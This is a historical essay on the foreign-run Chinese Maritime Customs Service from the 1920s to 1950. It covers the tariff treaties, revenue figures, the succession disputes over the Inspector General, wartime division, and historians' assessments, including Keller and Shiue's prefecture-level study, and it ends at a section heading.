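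But much of the difference between salt and customs was geographic. The salt works were scattered along the coast and deep inland, while the important custom houses stood on waterfronts where a cruiser could anchor. The unified Service preserved some national finance in a country with no national government. The credit it preserved also benefited the faction in Beijing, and Canton's complaint that southerners were paying for it was never answered on its merits.

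### The five powers in 1926

| Power | Holder in 1926 | Change since mid-1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff | The treaties; China still needed the powers' consent | Import duties brought back to a real 5 percent in 1919 and 1923; a surtax promised in 1922 but not yet granted |
| Assessing the duty | Foreign commissioners under the Inspector General | None |
| Holding the money | The Inspector General, in foreign banks, by now chiefly the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank | Taken over from the Chinese superintendents and their banks |
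| Deciding its use | Foreign creditors first, in a fixed order; the surplus went to domestic bonds that the Inspector General managed | Foreign ministers claimed a veto over releases of the surplus |
| Appointing the head | The government in Beijing, which had to choose a Briton while British trade led | None; Beijing used the power to dismiss in January 1927 |

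## How China recovered its tariff and its revenue, 1927–1950

When the Beijing cabinet dismissed Aglen, he handed the Customs Service to Arthur Edwardes, his chief secretary. Sir Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that Aglen would still receive the treatment due to an Inspector General for another year (Hansard 1927). Sir Miles Lampson, the British minister in Beijing, had arranged this partly in the hope that a new government might reinstate him. Instead, the Nationalists came to power from the south. They took Shanghai in March 1927, set up a government at Nanjing in April and captured Beijing in June 1928.

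### The contest over Aglen's successor

Frederick Maze, a Briton and Hart's nephew, was commissioner at Shanghai, the country's busiest port. He had served longer than Edwardes and got on better with the Nationalists. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, they invited him to become Inspector General in the south so that they could draw on the revenue of the ports they held. By one account they asked three times in 1927 and he refused each time, but Lampson believed Maze was scheming for a southern appointment that would split the Service.

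Aglen's title lapsed on 9 February 1928. That month Sir Sidney Barton, the British consul general at Shanghai, appealed to Maze as a loyal British subject to withdraw his candidacy. Maze replied that the matter lay between north and south and did not concern the foreign powers. Barton also reported that Maze offered to resign in return for a larger pension and a British decoration. Maze later said that Barton had misrepresented him. Barton was supporting the other candidate, but his report convinced Lampson and the Foreign Office that Maze could be bought.

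Japan wanted something in return for supporting Edwardes, and in January 1928 its officials suggested that Hirokichi Kishimoto, the Japanese chief secretary in Beijing, should be next in line. Lampson was willing to see Kishimoto confirmed as chief secretary but thought the Service would fall apart unless a Briton led it.

The Nationalists regarded Edwardes as a second Aglen. According to a press telegram of October 1928, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, Chinese newspapers accused him of closing the Canton custom house in June 1925 against the Chinese superintendent's orders, lending customs money to the Nationalists' enemies, and obstructing tariff autonomy. He denied all three accusations.

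Edwardes had spent months in Shanghai negotiating with T. V. Soong, the Nationalist finance minister and Chiang Kai-shek's brother-in-law. In October Soong recognised him as acting head, on terms that left him little authority. The finance ministry would appoint the commissioners on his recommendation, whereas Hart had controlled every posting for more than forty years. Edwardes also could not punish Maze, who became his deputy. In the same month, Zhou et al. write, the ministry set up its own Customs Office to supervise customs affairs nationwide. The Nationalists thus reduced the powers of the post before they replaced Edwardes.

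Edwardes then telegraphed Soong, without first consulting Lampson, to ask for authority to send Maze on a year's leave followed by retirement. The Foreign Office was about to conclude a tariff treaty with Nanjing and would not risk the treaty over a quarrel between two customs officers. Edwardes resigned on 31 December 1928, complaining, as The Spectator (1929) reported, of persistent interference with his control.

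The government appointed Maze in January 1929. He swore an oath of loyalty to the Nationalist Party as well as to the government. The main British newspaper in Shanghai called the oath demeaning, and much of the city's foreign society refused to receive him and his wife. Lampson had warned London that if Maze won, the Nationalists would conclude "that we no longer count". Chamberlain nevertheless told Lampson to give Maze the support due to his position.

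Britain had no legal grounds to object, because the notes of 1898 promised a British Inspector General and Maze was British. It was also not prepared to use force. Lampson wrote that in the old days "one could have thumped the table, mobilized the fleet", and Britain had done roughly that at Canton in 1923. But during the Canton boycott its defence planners had concluded that the empire could not take large-scale offensive action in China alone, and in September 1926 the United States had declined to join even a small naval operation against the strikers' boats. The Nationalists' military victories had won them the right to appoint the Inspector General, and Britain was too weak to stop them from rejecting its candidate.

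### The treaties of 1928–1930

China regained tariff autonomy by negotiation, though the powers were negotiating with a government that had just won a war. Soong and J. V. A. MacMurray, the American minister, signed the first treaty in Beijing on 25 July 1928. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Regulating Tariff Relations* (1928) gives the text, which annulled every earlier provision on import and export duties, transit dues and tonnage dues, and replaced them with "complete national tariff autonomy". The one condition was that neither country should discriminate against the other's trade. Britain signed a similar treaty at Nanjing on 20 December. The Directory and Chronicle's *Tariff Autonomy Treaty between China and Great Britain* (1938) gives its text, which removed all existing treaty limits on China's right to settle its own tariff.

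China's first national tariff took effect on 1 February 1929. It replaced the old 5 percent duty with rates from about 7 to about 27 percent, depending on the goods. The American treaty was not yet in force. It was to begin on 1 January 1929 if the two governments had exchanged ratifications by then, and otherwise four months after the exchange. They exchanged them on 20 February, so Americans formally kept their treaty right to the old duties until 20 June, more than four months after the new tariff began.

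Time's *Foreign News* reported that no great power except Japan seemed likely to challenge the new tariff. Japan alone could have blocked any further increase, because the new treaties kept the old rule of equal treatment.

Japan did not oppose the 1929 rates because they followed a graded schedule that its own delegates had helped to draw up at the Beijing conference of 1925–1926. It did not sign a tariff agreement until May 1930, and in return China promised not to raise duties on certain Japanese goods, including cotton cloth, for up to three years. The U.S. State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Minister in China (Johnson)* (1930), a telegram sent ten days before the signing, claimed for American trade any reduction that China gave to another country. The Japanese agreement took effect on the tenth day after signature, according to the text in the Directory and Chronicle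 (1933). In November 1930 China and the Netherlands exchanged ratifications of the last of the tariff treaties.

### What the new tariff brought in

China could now set its own rates on most goods, and it raised them again. The Evening Post's *Chinese Tariff* (1930) reported that a new schedule for January 1931 would affect 700 articles and bring in another hundred million dollars. Import duty for 1931 rose by 103 million.

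| Year | Import duty (million Chinese dollars) | All customs revenue (million Chinese dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 54 | 107 |
| 1928 | 72 | 128 |
| 1929 | 167 | 238 |
| 1930 | 212 | 281 |
| 1931 | 315 | 385 |
| 1932 | 236 | 312 |
| 1936 | 255 | 325 |

Customs revenue tripled in three years, partly because the Chinese dollar lost value. The dollar was made of silver, which lost roughly half its gold value between 1929 and 1931. In 1930 the government stopped charging import duty in silver and began charging it in a unit fixed to gold, worth 40 American cents. A duty of 100 units cost a merchant 100 Chinese dollars when the dollar was worth 40 cents, and 200 when it was worth 20. The figures in Chinese dollars for 1930 and 1931 therefore overstate the growth. But import duty more than doubled in 1929 alone, before most of silver's fall.

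The gold unit also ended the mismatch between silver duties and gold debts, because import duty now rose in silver terms along with the debts.

The government could now afford to give up other taxes. On 1 January 1931 it abolished lijin, along with the related transit dues and coast trade duty. Britain had offered a similar exchange of higher tariffs for the end of lijin in 1902, but the Nationalists acted on their own authority and set higher rates.

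Customs duties supplied between 41 and 54 percent of the Nationalist government's receipts, including borrowed money, in each financial year from 1928–1929 to 1933–1934. Excluding loans, the share was between 54 and 67 percent. Before 1895, customs duties had supplied about a quarter of the revenue known to Beijing. The Nationalists depended on the ports far more than the Qing had because they left the land tax to the provinces and controlled only part of the country.

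### The money and the staff

Soong founded the Central Bank of China in November 1928 and was its first governor. Until then the Inspector General had kept the duties at the Hongkong and Shanghai Bank. Soong's ministry moved them to the new bank in stages, beginning with the money not needed for foreign debts, and by 1932 the Central Bank was receiving the whole revenue. Maze still arranged the payments to foreign bondholders, but he could no longer withhold the money as Aglen had.

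Foreign creditors kept their first claim on the revenue, because the loan contracts were still in force and the government wanted to be able to borrow. But foreign diplomats lost their say over the surplus, most of which went to Chiang's armies and payments on domestic bonds. In the early 1930s military spending took more than 40 percent of the government's budget, and debt payments another 24 to 35 percent.

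Chinese officers advanced more slowly than China regained its revenue. Edwardes had suspended the hiring of foreigners in February 1927, when nobody knew whether the Service would survive. Maze had the ban eased to allow the hiring of some foreign tidewaiters, who boarded and watched ships in port, but otherwise the Service was to hire foreigners only for technical skills. He opened senior posts to Chinese staff and set up competitive scholarships for them to study customs work abroad.

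SOAS's *Frederick Maze* (2020) credits Maze with progressively removing the need for foreign staff. The foreigners themselves left much more slowly, and no Chinese officer reached either of the top two posts until the war with Japan had broken up the Service. Horowitz calls the Nationalists' demand for Chinese promotion perfectly reasonable, and Qing officials had been making the same demand since the turn of the century.

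### Why the Nationalists kept a foreign head

By 1932 the government set the tariff, held the revenue and had a foreign Inspector General who had sworn to obey it. It could presumably have appointed a Chinese one instead. But more than half its ordinary income passed through the custom houses, and it had borrowed heavily against that income. If the change had frightened the staff or the bondholders, the government could have lost far more than it saved on his salary.

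A foreign head was also useful while the treaties lasted. Foreign merchants still could not be tried in Chinese courts, so the Service had to argue its cases with consuls. And Maze could deal with the generals who held ports outside Nanjing's control. According to Horowitz, he was quite willing to agree that once the foreign debts were paid, the rest of a port's duties should go to the local authorities. A Chinese official sent from Nanjing would probably have had more trouble making such bargains, because the generals would have treated him as Chiang's man.

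The government gave up little control under the arrangement. In 1929 and 1930 Maze, the British Inspector General, negotiated on its behalf with the British authorities in Hong Kong for the right of Chinese customs vessels to patrol the colony's waters. Higher duties had made smuggling much more profitable, and Hong Kong, where most goods landed free of duty, was the obvious base for it. The British wanted rights for their own ships on China's inland rivers in return, and the talks failed. In 1930 Lampson wrote disparagingly of Maze's dealings with the Chinese government, "He merely carries out their orders."

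| Power | Holder in 1936 | What brought the change since 1926 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff | The Nationalist government | Negotiation with the treaty powers, after the Nationalists' military victory |
| Assessing the duty | The Customs Service, with more Chinese officers but still many foreign commissioners | Chinese political pressure; the change was only partial |
| Holding the money | The Central Bank of China | An order of the finance ministry, which the powers no longer tried to resist |
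| Deciding its use | The finance ministry, after payments on the foreign debts | The foreign ministers lost their say over the surplus; the loan contracts stood |
| Appointing the head | The Nationalist government | Military victory, and Britain's unwillingness to use force |

### Custom houses taken by force

The recovery was vulnerable to rivals who could seize the ports. In June 1930 General Yan Xishan, who was at war with Chiang, had the British journalist Bertram Lenox Simpson seize the custom house at Tianjin, the main port of north China. Maze declared the port closed, but the foreign governments, which had sent warships to Canton in 1923 to prevent a seizure there, told their ships to pay Simpson anyway. The affair ended in October, when Zhang Xueliang, the ruler of Manchuria, sided with Chiang and sent troops to take the city. Gunmen had shot Simpson two days earlier, and he died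 of his wounds.

Japan's army overran Manchuria from September 1931 and set up a client state, Manchukuo, in March 1932. That summer Manchukuo took over the Manchurian custom houses and kept their revenue. The largest was at Dalian, in territory that Japan had leased since 1905. Its Japanese commissioner stopped sending the duties to Shanghai, and when Inspector General Frederick Maze dismissed him, he carried on in Manchukuo's service. China could do little except treat the lost ports as closed and tax goods from Manchuria when they arrived in the rest of the country.

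Customs revenue fell by 73 million dollars in 1932, partly because of the world depression and fighting at Shanghai. The treaty powers protested in writing but sent no ships. The revenue had stayed out of generals' hands because some navy was ready to protect the customs houses, not because the staff was foreign, and no navy was ready to protect them against Japan.

### Maze in occupied Shanghai

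Japan launched a full invasion of China in July 1937. By the end of the year it held Shanghai and Nanjing, and Chiang's government was moving inland to Chongqing. Maze's office stood in Shanghai's International Settlement, which Japan did not occupy because it was not yet at war with Britain or the United States. The government ordered him to move to Chongqing. He stayed in Shanghai and kept the custom houses running in the occupied ports.

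According to Horowitz, Maze stayed because he wanted to keep paying the bondholders, keep the Service in one piece, and protect his staff in occupied China from charges of collaboration. Maze complained that a government 1,600 miles away expected him to uphold its authority "without a vestige of their protection". But staying meant making concessions. In May 1938 Britain and Japan agreed, without China's consent, that duties from the occupied ports would go into Japan's Yokohama Specie Bank, which would pay those ports' share of the foreign debts. Custody of most of the revenue thus passed to Japan while Maze was still in office. In January 1939 the Chinese government announced that it would no longer make up the occupied ports' share of the debt payments.

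SOAS says Maze kept the Japanese from placing their nationals in key positions, but Horowitz says Maze gave in to their demand for a Japanese commissioner at Shanghai, the most important position below his own. Horowitz is more specific and probably right on this point, though Maze may well have held off other appointments.

Aglen had defended the unity of the Service on similar grounds in 1911, with more success, because neither side in the revolution could have seized all the ports. In 1938 Japan held nearly all the important ports, so a unified Service under Maze mostly served Japan. Maze's office was safe only while Japan was at peace with Britain, and Horowitz finds it remarkable that he made no plans to move inland if the war spread.

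### Two Services

On 8 December 1941, Japan attacked British and American territory and occupied the International Settlement. Wang Jingwei, a former Nationalist leader who headed a client government for the Japanese at Nanjing, dismissed Maze and appointed Kishimoto, Japan's candidate for the post in 1928. Kishimoto tried to keep the Japanese and Chinese officers. The British and Americans lost their posts, and the Japanese interned many of them. In March 1942 the Japanese arrested Maze for espionage and held him for some weeks in a military police prison.

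He was freed in a prisoner exchange that summer and went to Chongqing to reclaim his office. Horowitz says that the government curtly dismissed him, but by another account he resumed the post in March 1943 and retired at the end of May. His successor was his American assistant, Lester Knox Little. Little's deputy, Ding Guitang, was the first Chinese officer to reach the leadership of the Service.

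From late 1941 until 1945, two Inspectors General each claimed to run the Chinese customs. Kishimoto held the ports and the headquarters. The government that Britain and the United States recognised had legally appointed Little, but he had almost no foreign trade to tax, so his staff oversaw an emergency excise on goods inside China. On paper, the Chinese government now held all five powers more fully than at any time since 1842, but it could use them only in the interior.

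### The end of extraterritoriality

On 11 January 1943 Britain and the United States signed treaties with China that gave up extraterritoriality. A Chinese court could now try a British or American smuggler, and the commissioners no longer needed a consul's help to have him fined. In notes attached to its treaty, Britain also gave up any right to insist on a British Inspector General, which ended the promise of 1898.

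The two governments negotiated these treaties as China's allies and wanted to keep it in the war. They were also giving up little that they could still use, because Japan had occupied the treaty ports and interned the people whom the consular courts had protected. China had pressed for the change since the 1920s but got it only after the foreign position had collapsed. Japan lost its own privileges with its defeat in 1945.

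### The last foreign Inspector General

When Japan surrendered, Little and Ding hurried back to the coast to reopen the custom houses. Ding was arguably the more important of the two. Horowitz calls the foreign-run Service an anachronism by then, since China set its own tariff, tried foreigners in its own courts and governed the former foreign concessions. British diplomats had valued the Inspector General's post as a source of influence. The Americans did not take much interest in it and gave limited support to Little, the American who now held it.

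The Service had built its reputation on honest, well-paid officers. During the civil war between the Nationalists and the Communists, inflation destroyed the value of their pay, and accusations of corruption followed. Little decided to follow the Nationalist government to Taiwan if ordered, but he also planned for the customs to keep working on the mainland. Ding contacted the Communists in 1949, and Zhou Enlai, who became the first premier of the People's Republic, encouraged him to expect that the staff could keep their posts.

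The Service ended in 1949 or 1950, depending on what one takes it to have been. In 1949 the Communists won the mainland, the People's Republic set up its own customs administration, and Little moved to Taiwan with what remained of his. Foreign leadership ended in 1950, when Little resigned and Chinese officers succeeded him. Neither date marks the end of the staff's work, and Ding stayed in the mainland customs for a time after the revolution.

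## Why Britain did not govern China, and what each side paid and gained

In October 1860 a British and French army of fewer than 20,000 men held a gate of Beijing, and the emperor had fled beyond the Great Wall. Two years earlier the British Crown had taken over the government of India from the East India Company. In China, by contrast, the British got their treaty signed and left the capital within weeks. Foreigners ran the customs for another ninety years, but no foreign power ever governed the whole country. Outsiders seem to have gained the benefits of ruling China without the expense. That depends on whether Britain could have ruled China, and on who paid for the arrangement it had instead.

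### The reasons British officials gave

Hardly anyone in the British government proposed to conquer China, so ministers seldom had to say why they would not. Their reasons came out in arguments over smaller steps. In 1862 British forces began helping the Qing drive Taiping rebels back from Shanghai, and critics accused the government of repeating the conquest of India, which had begun with interference in other people's wars. *Great Britain and the Taipings* (Gregory, 1969) follows the dispute through Parliament and the Foreign Office papers. Lord Naas told the House of Commons in July 1863 that Britain was heading for a Chinese protectorate, or "even perhaps an Anglo-Chinese empire". Ministers answered that they meant to intervene only within limits and that the comparison with India was irrelevant, and neither side argued that an empire in China was desirable.

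Members repeatedly raised the cost. One calculated that the British forces in China already cost a million pounds a year, equal to an extra penny on the income tax. James White, a former China merchant, said that the taxpayer would end up paying for "a gigantic scheme of interference". The radical John Bright thought the trade was far too small, given the size of the population, to justify such commitments.

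Frederick Bruce, the British minister in Beijing, was more worried about being drawn in. He wrote in May 1862 that if the Taiping overthrew the dynasty, China would break into pieces, each looking for a foreign protector. He therefore wanted a Chinese government strong enough to keep order. He also thought France and Russia were less troubled than Britain by the idea of Western empires in China, and he kept British involvement small to avoid encouraging them. Early in 1861, Thomas Wade, the former customs inspector, used the example of India to warn the Qing what foreign help in a civil war could lead to.

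The policy lasted through the decade. In 1867 the foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, told Rutherford Alcock, the minister in Beijing, that Britain should lead the Chinese towards change, not force them. In 1868 his successor, Lord Clarendon, promised a Chinese mission that Britain would not apply unfriendly pressure inconsistent with China's independence. According to the *Memoirs of Sir Percy Cradock* (1993), by a later British ambassador to Beijing, "old China hands" wanted a protectorate over the Yangtze valley, while the Foreign Office doubted the value of the market and preferred "limited liability". The merchants were less united than this suggests. When the Commons voted on the Taiping intervention in July 1862, the government won 197 to 88, but nine of the 23 merchants and former merchants who voted opposed even that much involvement.

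Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because British governments often professed reluctance and annexed territory anyway. The Victorian Web quotes an 1883 work in which England still "discourages any increase of territory in tropical countries already occupied by native races", though Britain had occupied Egypt the year before.

### Whether Britain could have ruled China

The East India Company conquered India piecemeal over about a century. It fought rulers who were often at war with one another and used the taxes from each conquered territory to pay for the next campaign. China had one government, and its provinces had no history of inviting European companies to settle their quarrels. An invader could take the capital, as Britain and France did in 1860, but would still have had to hold the provinces. After the mutiny of 1857, Britain kept more than 60,000 British soldiers in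 India in addition to a larger Indian army, and China had more people than India.

The Qing could still resist European forces, though they were weak at sea and in open battle against European guns. In June 1859 the forts at Dagu, which guarded the river route to Tianjin and Beijing, drove off a British squadron with heavy losses. Provincial armies under Zeng Guofan and other officials were mainly responsible for defeating the Taiping. Gregory judges the British contribution useful but too limited to have been decisive. An occupying power would have faced those same officials, who could raise troops and taxes without Beijing's help. In 1900, after living through the siege of the legations, Hart considered the partition of China and advised the powers to patch up the existing dynasty instead.

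Rivalry among the powers was another obstacle, and it grew over time. France had fought beside Britain in 1860 and would have expected a share of any conquest, and Russia had just taken a large territory north and east of Manchuria. But Gregory found no alarm in London in the early 1860s that Russia might displace British trade on the Yangtze, and he concludes that fear of other powers was a general worry, not a main reason for what Britain did. By 1898, Russia, Germany and France were taking leases on the coast, and Britain would have faced three armed competitors if it had tried to take the Yangtze valley. Britain asked China only for a promise not to give the valley to anyone else.

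### Informal control as the cheaper choice

John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson gave the best-known general explanation in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953). They rejected the earlier view that Britain lost interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century, pointing out that between 1841 and 1851 it took New Zealand, Natal, Sind, the Punjab, Hong Kong and more. They argued that Britain consistently wanted to open other economies to its trade and keep them open. In their account, it relied on influence where a local government would protect trade, and annexed territory where none could or would. The choice depended on the territory's value, the strength of its government, its rulers' readiness to cooperate and the freedom that rival powers allowed.

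China fits this account well. The Qing court had signed treaties, needed revenue and had a minister, Prince Gong, who was willing to work with foreigners, so a Briton in Chinese employment could give merchants most of what they wanted from a government. The account also explains the two wars, which a simple preference for peaceful trade does not. In 1850 Palmerston, then foreign secretary, wrote that governments such as China's needed a "dressing" every eight or ten years to keep them in order.

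D. C. M. Platt, a historian of British trade and diplomacy, objected in 1968 that mid-Victorian governments did much less for their merchants than the theory requires. He argued that they sought equal access for everybody and then left traders to look after themselves. The customs are good evidence for this view, since Bruce supported the Chinese customs against British merchants in the 1860s and the treaty tariff gave British goods no preference over German or American ones. The wars are harder to reconcile with his view, because Britain used force to obtain that access.

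Gregory's findings also make it difficult to call informal control the cheaper choice, since that suggests somebody compared the costs. He found that men on the spot set much of British policy towards the Taiping before London or even the minister in Beijing could decide anything, and that nobody fully controlled it. Officials in 1862 feared the cost of empire, but he quotes no paper comparing the cost of ruling China with the cost of influencing it.

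The theory is also hard to test, because it counts annexation in the Punjab and restraint in China as results of the same policy. It explains why Britain supported the Customs Service better than it explains why Britain did not govern China. If the provinces would have resisted and the other powers would have claimed shares of China, Britain had no easy conquest to turn down.

### Who paid

| Cost | Who paid |
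|---|---|
| Wars of 1839–1842 and 1856–1860 | British and French taxpayers, and China through indemnities |
| Warships and garrisons | Foreign taxpayers |
| Consuls and consular courts | Foreign governments |
| The Customs Service's salaries and offices | The Chinese government, out of the duties |
| Lighthouses and harbour works | Shipowners, mostly through tonnage dues |

The military costs were large. A million pounds was about three million taels, more than a third of the duties the Customs Service assessed in 1865, and those duties belonged to China. The treaties signed at Tianjin in 1858 ended one war, but as the State Department later recalled, it took another to enforce them before the two sides had even exchanged ratifications. Losing the wars cost China 21 million dollars in 1842 and 16 million taels in 1860, besides the damage from the fighting. Foreigners did not pay for the Service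 itself, the part of the system that looked most like government.

Staying out of China may not have saved British taxpayers the cost of governing it, since in India, Indian taxpayers paid for the officials, the courts and the army. Britain did avoid the cost of conquest and the risk of a rebellion like that of 1857. But it also went without a land tax it could spend and an army it could send abroad at local expense, both of which it had in India. Foreigners in China got only the few benefits of rule that the treaties or loan contracts listed.

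### What foreigners gained

Britain benefited mainly from the cap on China's duties. The 1858 treaty tariff let China charge about 1.5 pence on a pound of exported tea. Britain charged 17 pence on the same pound when it arrived, and no treaty limited that rate. In 1869 Alcock agreed to let China raise its duties on opium and exported silk, but British merchants protested, and in 1870 the British government refused to ratify the agreement. When the cap ended in 1929, China's receipts from import duty more than doubled in a year, a rough measure of the revenue it had been losing. Some of that money had gone to Chinese households through cheaper cloth and kerosene, but Chinese manufacturers went without the protection that a higher tariff might have given them.

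Honest merchants also gained from predictable duties, and bondholders from regular repayment, even after 1911.

The government of India also had a large stake in the opium trade. Gregory puts opium at about one-sixth of British revenue in India around 1860, and the trade rules of 1858 had just made importing it legal in China. He argues that Britain did not attack the Taiping to protect this trade, as is commonly claimed. The rebels banned opium, but traders and Indian officials had seen too many bans to worry about another, and one member of the Indian government thought the fighting was helping sales by disrupting Chinese poppy growers.

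Sales of British manufactures in China were disappointing. In 1852 W. H. Mitchell, an official in Hong Kong, reported that after ten years of open ports China bought less than half as much of them as Holland did. Chinese farming families wove their own cloth in the slack season, often from cotton they had grown, and it lasted longer than Manchester's. Palmerston told the Commons in 1864 that the merchants on the coast were merely the outlets through which the whole country's industry reached world markets. Gregory concludes that Britain had intervened to protect this future trade, since current trade was growing despite the rebellion, and that officials had exaggerated the prospects. Foreign business did expand later in the century, from 440 firms in the treaty ports in 1882 to 933 in 1899. But the economist C. F. Remer estimated that Britons had about 600 million US dollars invested in China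 in 1914, only some 3 percent of their holdings abroad.

### What the Qing gained

The Qing court gained a large revenue that its own officials could not easily hide from it. This revenue was most useful before the loans of the 1890s, while the court could still spend it. The foreign-run Service strengthened a dynasty that foreign armies had twice defeated, and foreign governments accepted this because they needed rulers in Beijing who could keep the treaties.

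Credit was a more mixed benefit. Lenders could rely on customs revenue for repayment, and the interest rate China paid fell between the 1870s and the 1890s, though partly because rates in Europe had also fallen. But from 1895 the court borrowed mainly to pay indemnities to the powers that had defeated it, and lenders' confidence in the customs allowed those powers to demand payment sooner.

### The comparison of prefectures, 1821–1899

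National accounts of gain and loss cannot show what would have happened without the foreigners. *The Economic Consequences of the Opium War* (Keller and Shiue, 2021) approaches this problem by comparing Chinese prefectures, administrative areas of several counties, using yearly observations from 1821 to 1899. Some prefectures acquired a treaty port, a foreign consulate or a customs station during those years, but most never did.

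No one recorded interest rates across China, so they worked them out from grain prices. A merchant who buys rice after the harvest and sells it in spring has money tied up in the meantime, and the price must rise enough to cover interest as well as storage. If rice costs 100 at harvest and 104 six months later, the rise is about 8 percent a year. A steeper rise, other things being equal, means dearer credit. For each grain in each prefecture and year they then estimated, in simplified form:

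*r* = *βF* + *θ* + *δ* + *ε*

Here *r* is the interest rate, and *F* is 1 if the prefecture had a treaty port or consulate that year and 0 if not. The term *θ* is the usual level for that grain in that prefecture, *δ* is whatever affected the whole province that year under the same weather, and *ε* is the remainder. The main estimate is *β*, which measures how far rates moved in a prefecture when foreigners arrived, compared with prefectures where they did not.

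The estimated effect is a reduction of 2.4 percentage points, over a quarter of the average interest rate of 7.4 percent. Rates across China rose from about 6 percent early in the period to 9.5 percent in its last twenty years, so credit near the foreigners became cheaper mainly relative to credit elsewhere. Foreigners do not appear to have picked places that were already doing better. Before 1842, population had been growing more slowly in the prefectures that later had treaty ports, and their average interest rate was 6.3 percent, against 6.6 percent in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was much the same when Keller and Shiue left out Shanghai or compared only the places that foreigners were most likely to choose.

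They also measured how far the effect reached, by asking whether a prefecture had a port or consulate at a given distance.

| Distance | Treaty port | Consulate |
|---|---|---|
| In the prefecture itself (either one) | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Up to 150 km | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| 150–300 km | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 300–450 km | −0.8 | No clear effect |
| 450–600 km | No clear effect | No clear effect |

At 300 to 450 kilometres the reduction was still about a tenth of the average rate, although that estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. Most of the effect came from ports with a large export trade. In the study, 87 percent of the prefectures were affected to some degree.

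Within a prefecture, consulates lowered interest rates more than treaty ports did. Keller and Shiue attribute the fall to safer lending under consular law, because the presence of foreign banks and firms did not explain it. Rates were lowest near consulates with the fullest legal powers. Keller and Shiue judged these powers by the scope of the court, the right of appeal, prisons in China and foreign assessors at trials. Chinese owners could also use these courts by putting land under a foreigner's name. By one estimate, half of such cases involved no foreign interest.

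Industry tended to grow where there were foreigners. Prefectures with a port or consulate had about 13 percent more Chinese-owned industrial firms, and more machinery and steam engines.

The evidence on public order comes from the *Veritable Records*, the dynasty's chronicle of business that reached the emperor. Keller and Shiue used a program trained on an earlier historical catalogue to identify about 24,000 protests and sort them by type. Foreign presence had no clear effect on armed clashes involving militias. They estimate that protests by secret societies, the sworn brotherhoods and sects that often opposed the dynasty, were about 50% more common where a port or consulate lay within 150 kilometres. The average prefecture had one such protest every six years, so the increase is roughly one more every twelve years. They found no significant rise in the ports' own prefectures and suggest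 that foreign troops pushed the societies into the surrounding countryside.

Keller and Shiue interpret this as a loss of state capacity, meaning that the Qing had become less able to enforce their own rules. The seizure of Shanghai in 1853 by a group with triad connections is an example. But the records could also show more protest because officials near the ports reported more of it, or because trade attracted migrants who protested. Beijing also gained a large new revenue in the same decades, which is another kind of state capacity. Keller and Shiue leave the net effect on the different forms of capacity to future research.

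### What the comparison can say about the customs

The findings on interest rates and protest concern treaty ports and consulates. For customs stations, Keller and Shiue tested only the link with industrial growth. Prefectures with a station had about 27 percent more industrial firms, but the figure fell to between 15 and 21 percent after accounting for the volume of foreign trade through each station, so some of the apparent effect came from trade. Nearly all the larger ports had a station, a consulate, steamers and foreign firms, which makes it very hard to isolate the effect of the customs stations.

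A more basic limit is that a comparison between prefectures cannot measure effects they all share. If the Customs Service sent more money to Beijing, it could have helped or harmed every prefecture, including those hundreds of kilometres from any foreigner. Keller and Shiue mention that customs revenue let China borrow abroad more cheaply, but that benefit went to the national treasury, so their estimates cannot capture it. The estimates also omit the cost of the indemnities, which the court spread over all the provinces, and the revenue lost to the treaty tariff. The data stop in 1899, before foreigners had custody of the duties.

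Grain prices may also be an unreliable measure of the cost of loans. A port that steamers could supply with rice in spring would have had a smaller seasonal rise in prices even if loans there cost as much as elsewhere. The stronger effect of consulates is evidence against this explanation, but it does not rule it out, because most consulates were in ports.

### Murphey's fly on an elephant

Before this work, many historians thought that foreigners had changed little in China, for good or ill. Rhoads Murphey, an American scholar of Asian port cities, called Shanghai the key to modern China in 1953 but later turned against the idea. In *The treaty ports and China's modernization*, Murphey (1970) asked what had gone wrong. In India the British had built Calcutta and Bombay into centres from which they remade the country around them. In China they found a dense commercial economy with its own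 merchants, credit and transport, which used the treaty ports without coming under their control. In 1974 he compared the ports to "a fly on an elephant". On this view, Britain also had little to gain from ruling China, because Chinese merchants would still have handled trade in the interior.

The two accounts partly measure different things. Murphey asked whether foreigners had transformed China, and the figures on industry suggest that they had not. Keller and Shiue count only 356 Chinese-owned industrial firms by 1899, in an empire of some 400 million people, and a 13 percent increase in so small a number made little difference to the economy. Their findings on interest rates challenge Murphey more seriously, since cheaper credit hundreds of kilometres inland would have reached farmers and shopkeepers who had never seen a foreigner.

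Murphey also argued in 1977 that double counting had inflated recorded imports and exports by close to 100 percent. In their survey of China's foreign trade, Keller and Shiue answer that the Customs Service recorded re-exports separately, so historians can subtract them to find each port's real trade. Even after this correction, foreign trade was small compared with what Chinese merchants traded among themselves.

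## What historians have taken the Customs Service to be

Historians disagree about whose office the Customs Service was, and figures on credit and industry do not settle the question. Some have described the Service as a partnership, others as a tool of imperialism, a department of the Qing state or a builder of the modern Chinese state. The Service's officers wrote the earliest accounts, and later historians on every side have worked largely from papers that its officers wrote, kept or printed.

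### The Service's own account

Between 1910 and 1918, Hosea Ballou Morse, an American who had spent more than thirty years in the Service, published a three-volume history of China's foreign relations. He called the years 1861–1893 the period of "submission" and 1894–1911 the period of "subjection". He clearly did not think the powers had treated China as an equal, but he and his colleagues described the Service itself as an honest office working for a government that badly needed one.

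Frederick Maze did the most to establish this view. Under him the Service published a book on its lighthouses in 1932 and, from 1936 to 1940, seven volumes of documents that Stanley Wright selected, including formerly confidential circulars. Wright's long biography of Robert Hart followed in 1950. In his 2006 article "Purloined Letters", the historian Robert Bickers showed that Maze had sponsored histories of the Service and managed the release of Hart's letters.

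The headquarters archive burned in 1900, so historians of the Service's first forty years depended heavily on Hart's private letters, above all those to James Duncan Campbell, who ran his London office. Whoever controlled the letters could influence what people later knew about Hart.

Maze also had a personal reason to care how people remembered his uncle, Hart. Many foreigners in Shanghai thought Maze had betrayed his country by swearing loyalty to the Nationalists. If Hart had always served the Chinese government, Maze was carrying on the family tradition. This account of Hart also reassured the Nationalists that the Service they had inherited was really theirs.

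The Service's documents about itself are not necessarily false. It did publish its accounts, and van de Ven notes that even hostile Chinese historians praise its lack of corruption. Its self-portrait is least convincing on staffing. Hart and Aglen both said they worked for a Chinese institution, yet over more than sixty years neither gave a Chinese officer a position of authority. Many of the circulars about respect for Qing officials don't mention this.

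### Fairbank's synarchy

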